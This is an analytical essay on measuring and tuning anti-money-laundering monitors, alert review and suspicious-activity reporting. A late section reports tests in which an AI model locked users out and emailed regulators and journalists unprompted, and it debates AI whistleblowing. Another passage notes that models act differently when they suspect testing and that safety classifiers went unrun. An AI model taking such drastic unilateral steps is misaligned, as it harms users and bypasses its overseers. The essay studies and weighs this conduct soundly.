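In 2023, while preparing to replace its monitoring system, TD Bank compared the old and new systems on the same data. Over a test period of five and a half months, the new system would have covered about $1 trillion more in wire transfers than the old one. Between August 2023 and February 2024, executives saw at least four presentations on the differences. FinCEN found that they did not introduce other safeguards or tell regulators, and that the bank began to act only after a regulator learned of the gaps.

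Comparing two systems shows which transactions one system never checked, but someone still has to review those transactions to learn how many are violations. Both systems can also miss the same violations, especially if their developers trained them on the same investigators' past decisions.

### Sampling transactions without an alert

None of these methods shows how many violations the system misses. Reviewing a random sample of transactions that raised no alert can provide an estimate, but violations are so rare that a small sample will usually contain none.

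Suppose the bank in the running example reviews 1,000 random transactions from the 984,215 that raised no alert. The sample will contain 0.2 violations on average and has an 82% chance of containing none. The reviews take 333 hours at 20 minutes each.

A clean sample of 1,000 unflagged transactions is weak evidence that the monitor works. If a share *p* of the unflagged transactions are violations, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 includes none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. A clean sample therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only a share above 0.3%, or more than about 2,950 misses. With 2,950 misses, the monitor would be catching 21% of violations, not 80%. The bank would have to review about 14,600 transactions to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 200 misses, which would take almost as long as working through its whole alert queue.

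Sampling just below the cut-off is more efficient if the monitor's scores are at all informative, because misses should then be more common there. For example, 120 of the 200 misses might be among the 20,000 unflagged transactions with the highest scores.

| Where the bank takes its 1,000 transactions | Size of group | Misses in group | Misses expected in sample | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
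| All transactions without an alert | 984,215 | 200 | 0.2 | 82% |
| The band just below the threshold | 20,000 | 120 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Everything below that band | 964,215 | 80 | 0.08 | 92% |

A sample from the band should contain about six violations. If the reviewers find exactly six, the best estimate is 120 misses in the band, with a 95% range of about 44 to 260. That range is wide, but it shows that the threshold is letting violations through.

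The result applies only to the band. If the bank assumed the same rate of violations in all its unflagged transactions, it would estimate about 5,900 misses instead of 200. If it ignored everything below the band, it would overlook 80 violations. The bank might sensibly take most of its sample from the band and spread the rest over lower scores, where it can at least check for obvious failures.

The bank should also draw part of the sample from its payment records instead of the monitor's files. A transaction that never reached the monitor has no score, so a sample of transactions just below the threshold would miss it. TD Bank's monitor didn't cover domestic ACH transfers, so sampling monitored transactions would never have found one.

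Reviewers will fail to recognise some of the violations they sample. If they recognise 70%, as they do with true alerts in the running example, they will find about four of the six. They may do worse if they know that the monitor raised no alert, since they might take that as evidence of innocence. Mixing the sampled items into the ordinary queue without a label would avoid this.

### After someone finds a miss

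An organisation that discovers a missed violation has to fix the monitor and search past transactions for similar violations. This search, often called a *lookback*, usually takes much longer than the fix, as it did at Coinbase. Regulators also order lookbacks. After finding that TD Bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions, FinCEN required it to hire an independent consultant to search for other reports it should have filed. LexBlog describes a similar OCC order against a much smaller community bank.

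A lookback can repeat the original mistake if the same people apply the same standards. To guard against this, the American Express order requires an outside consultant to review old investigations and reporting decisions as well as the monitoring, according to Bureaucracy Times. The consultant must also list for the regulator every case in which it recommended a report and the bank declined to file one, with the bank's reasons.

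Lowering the threshold catches violations that score just below it, but adds a lot of review work. If the bank in the running example lowered its threshold to include the whole band, it would flag 120 more violations and 19,880 more legitimate transactions. The share of violations flagged would rise from 80% to 92%, but alerts would more than double to 35,785 and precision would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%. The extra alerts would take about 6,670 hours to review, or 56 hours for each additional violation.

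The change could even reduce the number of violations the analysts report. They currently accept 70% of 800 true alerts, which is 560. After the change they would have 920 true alerts, but if the longer queue made them hurry and they accepted less than 61% of these, they would report fewer than 560.

A bank may leave a known gap in its monitoring because it fears that new rules would produce a flood of alerts. In 2018 TD Bank's internal auditors found that the monitor did not cover every country the bank considered high-risk. Managers responded by approving only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". Staff could therefore remove countries from the list but not add any. A later review found that covering all the high-risk countries in the rules on cash machines would increase monthly alerts by more than 250%. The staff recommended updating the list while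 changing another setting to limit the number of alerts. This may be reasonable if someone checks what the changed setting misses.

Such managers were weighing the expense of reviewing more alerts against the unseen harm from violations the system missed. TD Bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle the alerts from its new system. Some of the extra work was reviewing the kinds of activity that the old system had failed to flag.

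Some repairs don't depend on alerts, so they avoid creating a flood of them. In 2019 TD Bank's staff identified customers using *funnel accounts*, which take in cash in one place and pay it out soon afterwards in another, often abroad. Customers had withdrawn more than $750 million from cash machines in a sample of five high-risk countries, nearly half of it in Colombia. The bank took two years to introduce a manual check, which led to reports and closed accounts, although the bank never properly tested whether the check's settings were right. In 2024 it also lowered the limits on cash withdrawals in some high-risk countries. A lower limit restricts how much money a launderer can take out of each account, even if the monitor never flags the account.

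## Borderline alerts and when reviewers escalate them

Some alerts are still doubtful after a competent reviewer has read the whole file. Suppose the nurse says that her $62,000 is an inheritance and sends the bank a photograph of a lawyer's letter. The letter may be genuine, but it would also be easy to forge. If the analyst closes the alert, a launderer may go free, and if the bank reports her, it may be accusing an innocent woman. The analyst can also escalate the alert, but a second review costs money and may not settle the question.

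### Three kinds of doubt

Whether escalation helps depends on where the doubt comes from. The nurse's file is missing a fact that a probate record or a call to the law firm would probably supply. A senior colleague who reads the same file can't resolve the doubt any better than the analyst unless they can get that record. At UBS, an alert went through every stage of review without anyone learning who had sent the money.

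In other cases the facts are clear but the rule is vague. Suppose a company bans "excessive" hospitality from suppliers, and one of its buyers has accepted a $180 dinner. More evidence about the dinner won't show whether $180 is excessive, so someone with authority over the policy has to decide. That person should write the decision down, because it will also apply to similar cases.

A single ruling can affect many cases. The Dutch central bank told credit card companies to report all forms of fraud, including past cases where necessary. The companies' reports rose from 10,771 in 2023 to more than 420,000 in 2024, according to the *2025 Annual review* (2026) of FIU-the Netherlands, the financial intelligence unit that receives the country's reports. But a bank can't always get a ruling. Takáts (2006) points out in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that American rules leave "suspicious" vague on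 purpose, so that launderers can't learn exactly what to avoid.

Some alerts are borderline only for the software. A classifier may give a middling score to a payment unlike anything in its training data, even though any person can see that it is a school fee. Such alerts need a second judgement from someone who hasn't seen the first. Two reviewers who each get 20% of cases wrong will both be wrong in only 4% of cases if their mistakes are independent, but in 20% if they make the same mistakes. If the second reviewer starts from the first one's notes, the rate is probably closer to 20%.

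Reviewers can roughly identify the source of doubt by asking what two experienced colleagues would disagree about. The reviewer needs more evidence if one more document would settle the disagreement, and a ruling if the colleagues would still disagree after accepting all the same facts. An alert can need both.

### When to act and when to escalate

Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an alert is true. Dismissing it costs, on average, *p* times the harm of letting a violation go. Acting on it costs (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false accusation. The reviewer should therefore act when

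*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false accusation.

"Miss" here includes a true alert that the reviewer wrongly dismisses. This uses the same weighing as Douer and Meyer's rule, but is written for a reviewer who has already combined the alert with their own evidence.

Suppose an investigator puts the chance that the nurse is laundering money at 20%. Letting a launderer go would do $20,000 of harm, and a false accusation would do $4,000, counting staff time and what the nurse would suffer. Dismissing the alert does an average of $4,000 of harm (0.2 × $20,000), and acting on it does $3,200 (0.8 × $4,000). If the investigator has to decide now, they should act, although the nurse is probably innocent. With these figures, acting is better whenever the chance of laundering is above one in six.

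Both choices are expensive, so a second look may be worthwhile. Suppose a specialist recognises 90% of violations and correctly clears 85% of innocent customers. If the investigator follows the specialist's verdict, the average cost falls to $880. Of this, $400 comes from violations the specialist misses (0.2 × 0.1 × $20,000) and $480 from innocent customers the specialist wrongly accuses (0.8 × 0.15 × $4,000). The second look saves $2,320. If it takes three hours at $100 an hour, it costs $300, so the investigator should escalate.

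The same calculation gives different answers for other values of *p*.

| Chance that the alert is true | Best decision without help | Average cost of that decision | Average cost if the reviewer follows the specialist | Saving from a second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Dismiss | $200 | $614 | None |
| 5% | Dismiss | $1,000 | $670 | $330 |
| 20% | Act | $3,200 | $880 | $2,320 |
| 50% | Act | $2,000 | $1,300 | $700 |
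| 80% | Act | $800 | $1,720 | None |

A second look is worth most when the chance of a violation is about one in six, because the two immediate choices then have the same expected cost. People might expect the peak to be at 50%. At 1% and 80%, a second look is worth nothing because the specialist isn't accurate enough to change the decision. If the specialist called the 1% alert a violation, the chance of one would rise only to about 6%, and the investigator should still dismiss it. At $300 per look, escalation pays when the chance of a violation is between about 5% and 57%.

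Delay can also do harm. The nurse sent $40,000 to another bank two days after receiving the money, so a decision a month later may come too late to stop anything. If the bank freezes her account while she waits and she is innocent, she suffers even if the specialist clears her.

Nobody knows these amounts precisely, and the right decision can depend on them. If a false accusation did $8,000 of harm instead of $4,000, an investigator without access to a specialist should dismiss the nurse's alert. But even if a bank has never discussed the amounts, each of its analysts still makes the trade-off, and they probably make it differently from one another.

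### Alerts that show how doubtful they are

A yes-or-no alert doesn't show how strong a particular case is. The students in Bliss's experiment, for example, had no way to choose which alarms to answer. Graded alerts, such as "possible" or "probable", give people a reason to check some before others.

Experiments mostly support graded alerts. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988), people did a tracking task while judging whether a set of numbers contained a signal. Alarms that indicated how likely a signal was helped them divide their attention between the tasks and didn't necessarily add to their mental load. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded and yes-or-no alarms, also with two tasks at once. People trusted the graded system more, acted on its alerts more often and did better at both tasks.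 They did best when they could also check the underlying data. These were short laboratory tasks, so they don't show whether bank analysts would still pay attention to a "possible" alert after a year of mostly false ones.

Many classifier scores aren't probabilities, so they can't be used directly as *p* in the cost rule. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) tested three classifiers on synthetic bank transactions. For the simplest classifier, less than a third of the transactions that scored above 0.997 were laundering. An investigator who read 0.997 as near-certainty would accuse more than two innocent customers for every guilty one. A bank can correct this by checking how often past alerts at each score turned out to be right, as far as its labels allow.

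*Conformal prediction* lets a system mark doubtful cases without treating its scores as probabilities. A bank first scores labelled past cases that the classifier did not train on. Suppose 95% of the laundering cases score above 0.3 and 95% of the innocent ones score below 0.6. At an error level of 5%, the method rules out "laundering" for any new transaction below 0.3 and "innocent" for any above 0.6. A transaction that scores 0.45 keeps both labels and goes to a person.

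If new cases resemble the old ones, about 95% of laundering transactions and about 95% of innocent ones will keep the correct label. Shahbazi and colleagues set the two cut-offs separately because laundering is rare. With a single target for all transactions, a system could reach 95% while getting every laundering case wrong.

Their test set had 1,237,769 transactions, of which 2,094 were laundering. The share of doubtful cases depended heavily on the error level they chose.

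| Error level | Both labels, best classifier | Both labels, weakest classifier | Neither label, best classifier | Neither label, weakest classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 31% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 12% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

At a strict error level, the method rules out fewer labels, so more transactions keep both. At a loose level, it rules out so many that some transactions lose both. In the example above, a 20% level might rule out "laundering" below 0.55 and "innocent" above 0.4, which would leave the transaction at 0.45 with no label. The 10% level happens to fall between these extremes, but the transactions are no clearer there, so a bank that saw no ambiguous cases at that level could still have doubtful ones.

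A single label is also less reliable than it seems. At the 10% level, the best classifier gave about 180,000 transactions (14.6%) the single label "laundering". At most 2,094 of them can have been laundering, so about 99% of these labels were wrong. The guarantee covers the share of laundering transactions that keep the right label, but not precision, which is the share of "laundering" labels that are right. Shahbazi and colleagues suggest that the larger number of confident laundering labels would reduce investigators' work, but it would more likely overwhelm them.

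Some of the study's percentages are inconsistent. For one classifier, the share of all transactions that kept the correct label is nearly three points higher than the share among innocent transactions, even though innocent transactions make up 99.8% of the total. The pattern is still what the method should produce, but the exact shares may be wrong. The guarantee would also be weaker in a real bank, because launderers change their methods and the labels are only investigators' opinions.

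Neither a grade nor a double label shows the reviewer why a case is uncertain. A middling score can mean that the file contains too little information or that this kind of payment is new to the classifier, and the reviewer still has to work out which.

### Escalating for self-protection

Self-protection can lead analysts to escalate too much, just as it can lead them to accept false alerts. Escalating an alert instead of dismissing it takes a few minutes, but it puts someone else's name on the decision. If managers punish wrong dismissals and never question needless escalations, a cautious analyst will escalate nearly everything that isn't obviously harmless.

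Suppose the analysts escalate 5,000 alerts that they believe have a 1% chance of being true. At $300 each, the bank spends $1.5 million on second reviews that, under the costs above, should not change any decisions. It may also miss violations, because specialists with a longer queue have less time for the cases that need them.

Escalation of this kind is hard to detect from escalation rates, because a high rate may also mean that the cases are difficult. Before analysts escalate, a bank could ask them to write down their estimate of *p* and the question they want answered. An analyst who can't name a question is probably escalating to avoid blame.

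### Fines and weak reports

A bank also escalates a doubtful case when it files a suspicious activity report with the authorities, and it faces much the same incentives as the analyst. Regulators fine banks for failing to report but not for reporting innocent customers, who have included Bob Dole, the former US presidential candidate. Takáts worked out mathematically how a bank would respond to these incentives.

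His model follows a single transaction. The bank first decides whether to pay to monitor it. If it does, it receives a high or low signal that is usually right. It then decides whether to pay to file a report. The report can't convey how strong the suspicion is, so the government sees only whether the bank filed one and chooses how hard to investigate. If the government finds laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

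As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Monitoring costs $20, a report costs $100, and the government catches 10% of the laundering that banks don't report. The bank has three sensible strategies, and their average cost per transaction depends on the fine, *F*.

| Strategy | Average cost to the bank | Share of reports that are right |
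|---|---|---|
| Don't monitor | 0.01 × *F* | No reports |
| Monitor and report high signals | $38 + 0.001 × *F* | 50% |
| Monitor and report everything | $120 | 10% |

If the fine is below about $4,200, the bank saves money by not monitoring. Between $4,200 and $82,000, it monitors and reports only the transactions that look bad, which is what the government wants. Above $82,000, leaving even a low-signal transaction unreported is too risky, so the bank reports everything. Then 10% of its reports are right, the same as if the government had picked transactions at random.

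Takáts calls this "crying wolf". In his model, as the fine rises, the number of successful prosecutions first increases and then falls to what it would have been with no reports at all. He proposes lower fines, or a fee for each report. In the example, raising the cost of a report to $200 would double the upper limit to $164,000, because the bank would need a better reason to file. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government would then investigate harder, so a bank that failed to report would be more likely to get caught, and a smaller fine would deter it just as much.

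No real bank reports everything. Because the model has only two signals, its reports switch abruptly from good to useless, whereas real banks would gradually start reporting weaker suspicions. The mechanism depends only on a missed case costing the bank more than a report on an innocent customer, which seems true in most countries.

Takáts's own evidence comes from the United States, where fines and reports rose steeply from the mid-1990s, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks seemed to be filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". This pattern fits the theory, but prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and a national trend isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

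### Evidence from Italy

Italian data allow a closer test because the intelligence unit there rates each report's risk. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) followed 736 banks through 2012 and 2013, including 325 that supervisors inspected. The researchers compared each inspected bank's reports before and after the visit with those of similar uninspected banks.

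Inspections raised the number of reports by about 18%. The average inspected bank filed about 1.6 more reports per quarter that the intelligence unit rated low-risk and 1.7 more that it rated high-risk. The share of high-risk reports did not change measurably, which suggests that banks were not merely protecting themselves, since the extra reports should then have been mostly weak ones. Nearly all of the increase came from inspections that led to some disciplinary action, from a letter of reprimand to a fine.

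After an inspection, banks filed 17% more reports that they themselves rated high-risk, but only 7% more that they rated low-risk. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have become better at finding risky transactions, or may have wanted to look as if they had. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since the intelligence unit saw no such shift.

The study is good evidence that pressure doesn't have to make reports worthless, but it isn't evidence against Takáts's model, in which fines improve reporting only up to a limit. Banks that supervisors had just disciplined were probably reporting too little, so pressure to report more would help. The study also measured whether supervisors acted, not how large the fines were, and inspectors did not choose banks at random.

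*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, a second Italian study by dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), reaches the gloomier conclusion that banks had lowered their standard for reporting. It covers a slightly earlier period, 2009 to 2012, just after Italy moved from fixed reporting criteria towards banks' own judgement. The intelligence unit dismissed 7.5% of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008 and 20.7% in 2009.

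But by 2011 the dismissal rate had fallen to 4%, which the researchers attribute to a new computer system at the intelligence unit. A rate that changes so much with the unit's software is a doubtful measure of what banks are sending. The study also infers the banks' standard from the number of reports relative to recorded crime, so its finding that a lower standard goes with more reports follows partly from how it measures that standard. Both studies may be right, since banks could have filed badly while they learned the new system and better once supervisors corrected them, but Gara and colleagues have the stronger design.

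### Evidence from the Netherlands

In 2005, the Netherlands also moved from fixed criteria towards banks' judgement. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compares the Dutch experience with that of the United States. Dutch reports, excluding those from money-transfer firms, fell from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007. The intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' 2007 reports to be suspicious, and convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. American banks' reports rose from 163,000 in 2000 to 649,000 in 2007, while convictions declined.

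American regulators had fined individual banks between $24 million and $80 million. The Dutch maximum was €150,000, and most of the few offenders paid the prosecutor between €175 and €11,250. The Netherlands, with its lower fines, got fewer and apparently better reports, as Takáts would predict.

But in 2005 the Dutch authorities also raised one of the fixed thresholds for banks from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced reports by itself. The intelligence unit could also compare reports with police and tax records, so its success was partly due to its own data. Unger and van Waarden doubt that a country can simply copy the low fines. They think American banks report defensively because of the whole legal system, with its aggressive lawsuits and harsh penalties, and that lower fines for this one offence might not change much.

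The Dutch success may not have lasted. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2024*, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Year | Reports received | Declared suspicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More than 2 million | 180,578 | At most 9% |
| 2024 | Almost 3.5 million | 118,408 | About 3.4% |
| 2025 | More than 3 million | 92,043 | At most 3.1% |

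Much of the gap between the number of transactions reported and the number declared suspicious has causes other than needless reporting. In 2025, 51% of the reported transactions had no direct link to the Netherlands and only passed through a Dutch payment company. Some banks file one report for a hundred related transactions, while others file a hundred reports. The intelligence unit had also lost experienced investigators, so it could build fewer cases. A transaction that the unit hasn't declared suspicious may still be criminal.

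The 2025 figures show the value of judgement. Fixed thresholds produced 60% of the reports and a person's suspicion produced the other 40%, but suspicion accounted for about 87% of the transactions that the unit declared suspicious. A report based on suspicion was therefore roughly ten times as likely to be declared suspicious. This is partly because such reports come with an explanation, which gives investigators a starting point.

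In March 2026, the Dutch national audit office found that banks were spending huge sums on money laundering checks, with serious consequences for customers, and that it was unclear whether the system worked (DutchNews.nl, *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases*, 2026).

Takáts is probably right that fines can be too high, but neither country's experience shows how high is too high. A regulator who cut fines because of his model could set them so low that banks don't monitor.

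### When a language model finds wrongdoing

A language model may come across apparent wrongdoing without being asked to look for it. For example, a model matching a company's invoices with payments may find that a supplier with no website has the same address as the purchasing manager. The model can raise this with the user, decline to continue, or, if it has email access, report it to someone outside the company.

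Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes test scenarios in which the model had command-line access, saw evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and had been told to act boldly or take initiative. It frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and the police. In one example, it wrote to American regulators about apparently fraudulent clinical trial data.

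In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) staged a range of such cases and varied the conditions. The rate of outside reporting differed widely between families of models. It rose substantially when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally, and fell when the assigned task was more complex or when the model had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. Newer models have replaced those in both tests, so the rates are out of date. The sensitivity to wording is still a reason for caution, because whether a company gets reported may depend on one sentence in the instructions rather than on the strength of the evidence.

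Developers' guidance opposes outside reporting, at least for now. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, allows Claude to raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or refuse to take part. Claude may also report concerns through a channel approved by someone with the authority to do so. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be justified in principle once other options have run out, but wants Claude to treat this as essentially ruled out. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly instructs models not to make themselves enforcers of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example.

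The cost rule helps explain this preference. The model's uncertainty comes mostly from missing facts. The purchasing manager may have declared the connection years ago, or the supplier may be a spouse's business that the board approved. Asking the user does little harm and may produce the missing fact. Declining to continue does more harm if the suspicion is wrong, because it leaves an innocent user with unfinished work, but it accuses nobody. A report to the police can start an investigation that the company can't stop by explaining the facts.

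When wrongdoing is rare, false reports can outnumber correct ones, as they can for a bank. Suppose models carry out 10 million office tasks, and one in 10,000 involves serious wrongdoing. If the models report 90% of those cases and only 0.1% of the innocent ones, they will send 900 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistake, so one misunderstood accounting practice could lead to reports on every company that uses it. Anyone who knew that a model reported wrongdoing could also plant a forged document to get a rival investigated.

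There is still a serious case for outside reporting. If the user is the wrongdoer, raising the matter with them only warns them, and if the model declines to help, they can finish the job with another tool. Some harms, such as a dangerous drug with falsified trial results, are large enough to justify action at a low *p*. People generally admire an employee who goes to the regulator when the managers are all involved, and Anthropic concedes that its rule can make Claude fall short of what an exemplary professional would do. A fixed rule against outside reporting will leave some victims unprotected.

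For now, the case against letting a model report suspected fraud outside the company seems stronger, mainly because the model usually can't make the phone call or find the second document that would show whether an odd-looking invoice is fraudulent. A company can reduce the harm from this restriction by letting the model message its compliance department, where a person can look for the missing facts before anyone outside hears of the matter. This won't work if the person who reads those messages is part of the fraud.

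## Measuring what the system and its reviewers catch together

A bank catches a violation through its monitor only if the monitor flags it, someone reviews the alert, and that person acts on it. The share of all violations that get through these steps is the *joint detection rate*:

joint detection rate = *d* × *r* × *a*.

Here *d* is the share of violations that the system flags, *r* is the share of true alerts that someone reviews, and *a* is the share of reviewed true alerts that people act on correctly.

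In the running example, the monitor flags 80% of the 1,000 violations, analysts review every alert, and they act on 70% of the true ones. Together they catch 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 = 56%, or 560 violations. Of the other 440, the monitor misses 200 and analysts wrongly dismiss 240.

Each share applies only to the violations that remain after the previous step, so a bank can't substitute a figure that is easier to get. Its analysts decide 94% of alerts correctly, for example, but mostly by dismissing false ones. Using 94% for *a* would give a joint detection rate of 75%. *r* is the share of true alerts reviewed, which can be much higher than the share of all alerts reviewed if analysts start with the most suspicious. If software removes some alerts before anyone sees them, *d* should count only the violations that reach the queue.

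People also find violations without an alert, through staff tips or police inquiries. If *h* is the share of unflagged violations that they find this way, then

total share caught = *d* × *r* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *h*.

If tips and inquiries reveal 5% of the 200 misses, the bank catches 10 more violations, or 570 in all. (A tip can also expose a violation that the monitor flagged but an analyst dismissed. The bank should add those cases too, but count each violation once.) Reporting the two terms separately is useful because a rise in the second may mean that staff have become more observant or that the monitor is missing more.

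The joint detection rate does not account for innocent customers who are reported. If analysts accepted every alert, the rate would rise to 80%, but they would also report 14,985 innocent transactions. A bank should therefore publish the rate alongside the number of false alerts its reviewers accept, which is 749 in the example.

### Why a looser threshold can catch less

Suppose the bank lowers its threshold so that the monitor flags 900 of the violations, but also 4% of innocent transactions. The monitor now raises 40,860 alerts, and precision falls from 5.1% to 2.2%. These scores are less informative than in the earlier example, where 20,000 extra alerts added 120 violations. Whether the bank catches more violations depends on its reviewers.

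| Threshold and staffing | True alerts | Share reviewed | Share correctly acted on | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First threshold, all alerts reviewed | 800 | 100% | 70% | 560 |
| Looser, staff grow, same quality | 900 | 100% | 70% | 630 |
| Looser, staff grow, quality falls | 900 | 100% | 50% | 450 |
| Looser, same staff, alerts taken at random | 900 | 39% | 70% | 243 |
| Looser, same staff, highest scores first | 900 | 89% | 70% | 560 |

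Giving every alert 20 minutes would take 13,620 hours instead of about 5,260. If the larger team is as good as the old one, each additional violation it catches requires about 119 more hours of work. If the team's rate of correct action falls to 50%, the bank catches 110 fewer violations than before, with roughly two and a half times as many analysts.

With the old staffing, the analysts can review only 15,785 of the 40,860 alerts, or 39%. If they choose alerts at random, they see about 348 of the true alerts and act on 243. If they start with the highest scores, they review the same 15,785 alerts as under the first threshold and catch the same 560 violations, so lowering the threshold only adds to the unread queue.

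Investigators can still use a monitor that raises more alerts than they can handle if it ranks those alerts. Nahimana and Gaba therefore go slightly too far when they call capacity "the binding constraint" and argue that nobody can operate such a monitor, however well it detects. But any violation ranked below the point where the analysts stop is in practice missed, even though the bank's figures count it as flagged.

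A fixed team could also review every alert by spending less than eight minutes on each. Under full review, however long each review takes, the looser threshold catches more violations only if analysts correctly act on more than 62% of true alerts (560 ÷ 900). At exactly 62%, the bank could be catching the same 560 violations as before and none of the 100 new ones. The rate can therefore fall somewhat from 70% without the bank catching fewer violations. The new violations have lower scores and are probably harder to recognise, so they would lower the average even if the analysts worked as well as before. Below 62%, the extra alerts must have made the analysts worse at handling violations they used to catch.

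Innocent customers do worse under the looser threshold in any case. If analysts still accept 5% of false alerts, they would send 1,998 false reports instead of 749. They would also send 450 correct ones, so 82% of the bank's reports would concern innocent people, up from 57%.

The base rate, the flag rates, the 20 minutes, and the 70% and 50% are all assumptions, as is the old team keeping its 70% despite a huge backlog. The 39%, 243 and 62% are calculated from them. Research on the cry-wolf effect makes it plausible that reviewers act correctly less often when precision drops, but it can't show how large the fall would be at a particular bank. A bank that wants to use this calculation has to measure how often its own reviewers act correctly.

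### Following planted violations from start to finish

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI companies plant known flaws in the activity they monitor, then count the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. This share is one minus the joint detection rate. The paper's authors work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

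American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Airport screeners see images of fake weapons on their live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results only the tester knows.

A bank can plant 100 invented violations and track each one. If 20 raise no alert, none get stuck in the queue and analysts close 24 as harmless, the analysts act on the remaining 56, so the joint detection rate is 56%. The test also shows at which stage the other 44 were missed. The estimate is imprecise, since 56 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 46% and 66%, but planting 100 cases takes far less work than reviewing thousands of ordinary transactions to find a few misses. The bank has to intercept any reports about the planted cases before they reach the authorities.

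The result will probably overstate how much the system and its reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues point out that both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Invented cases may also be easier to catch than real ones, as can happen with simulated data.

### When reviewers' decisions train the next monitor

If a bank trains each new monitor on its analysts' decisions, its joint detection rate can fall from one year to the next even when the threshold and staff stay the same.

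At the end of the first year in the running example, the files contain 1,309 transactions that analysts accepted as violations and 14,476 that they dismissed. The accepted transactions include 749 innocent ones, and the dismissed transactions include 240 violations. The 200 violations that the system missed have no label because nobody reviewed them. Nahimana and Gaba add that confirmed reports, some of which banks misfile, arrive months after the event, so the labels are also out of date.

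Suppose the 1,000 violations are of two kinds. In 600 cases, customers split up cash deposits, a pattern analysts know well. In the other 400, customers move money through shell companies, which have no real business, and analysts often mistake these payments for ordinary trade. The monitor flags 500 of the deposit cases and 300 of the shell-company cases. Analysts act on 450 of the deposit cases but only 110 of the shell-company cases.

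The training data therefore contain 110 shell-company violations labelled as violations and 190 labelled as harmless. A classifier trained on them will tend to score such payments lower. Suppose that the same violations occur next year, and the classifier flags only 150 of the shell-company ones but does slightly better on deposits. Suppose also that it raises only 10,000 alerts, because it has learned not to flag much of what analysts used to dismiss.

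| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Split deposits flagged, of 600 | 500 | 520 |
| Split deposits caught | 450 | 468 |
| Shell-company payments flagged, of 400 | 300 | 150 |
| Shell-company payments caught | 110 | 55 |
| Joint detection rate | 56% | 52% |
| All alerts | 15,785 | 10,000 |
| Alerts that analysts accept | 1,309 | 1,272 |
| Precision as the bank records it | 8.3% | 12.7% |

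The second-year figure for accepted alerts includes an assumed 749 false ones, the same number as in the first year. The bank catches 37 fewer violations with the new monitor, even though the monitor appears to be a success because it raises a third fewer alerts and analysts accept a larger share of them. In the third year, the engineers will have only 55 correctly labelled shell-company payments to train on instead of 110.

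The analysts' mistakes are concentrated in one kind of violation, which affects what the classifier learns. If they had wrongly dismissed 30% of both kinds, the labels would be noisier, but we would not expect training on them to make the classifier score shell-company payments lower than deposits.

The misses cause a different problem. If engineers leave unflagged transactions out of the training data, the new classifier gets no examples of what the old one overlooked. If they instead count them all as innocent, as uninvestigated claims were in the Norwegian insurer's data, the new classifier is trained to ignore transactions like the 200 misses. A bank can reopen a sample of dismissed alerts and correct those labels before training, but the misses are much harder to find. These second-year figures are invented, and a real classifier might drift more slowly or hardly at all, but a bank would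 not detect the drift from its usual statistics.

### What the usual measures leave out

Managers mostly judge a monitoring programme by its alert volume, precision, override rate, reports per alert and time to close, all of which can improve without the programme catching any more violations.

| Measure | What it leaves out | How to improve it without catching more |
|---|---|---|
| Alert volume | Violations that raise no alert | Raise the threshold or cap the alerts |
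| Precision, as recorded | Misses, and reviewers' mistakes in both directions | Keep only the highest scores, or accept doubtful alerts |
| Override rate | Whether the overrides were right | Accept more alerts, or switch off rules that reviewers dislike |
| Reports per alert | Whether the reports concern real violations | Report related transactions separately |
| Time to close | The quality of the review, and alerts still open | Close easy alerts first, or start the clock late |

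Precision, reports per alert and override rate often come from a single count of analysts' decisions. If a bank treats those decisions as the truth, reviews every alert and files one report per accepted alert, then accepting 8.3% of alerts makes its precision and its reports per alert both 8.3%, and its override rate 91.7%. A dashboard that shows all three provides no more evidence than a dashboard that shows one.

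Low alert volume may mean a monitor is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case at the AI developer Anthropic. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there. A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so the classifiers produced no alerts.

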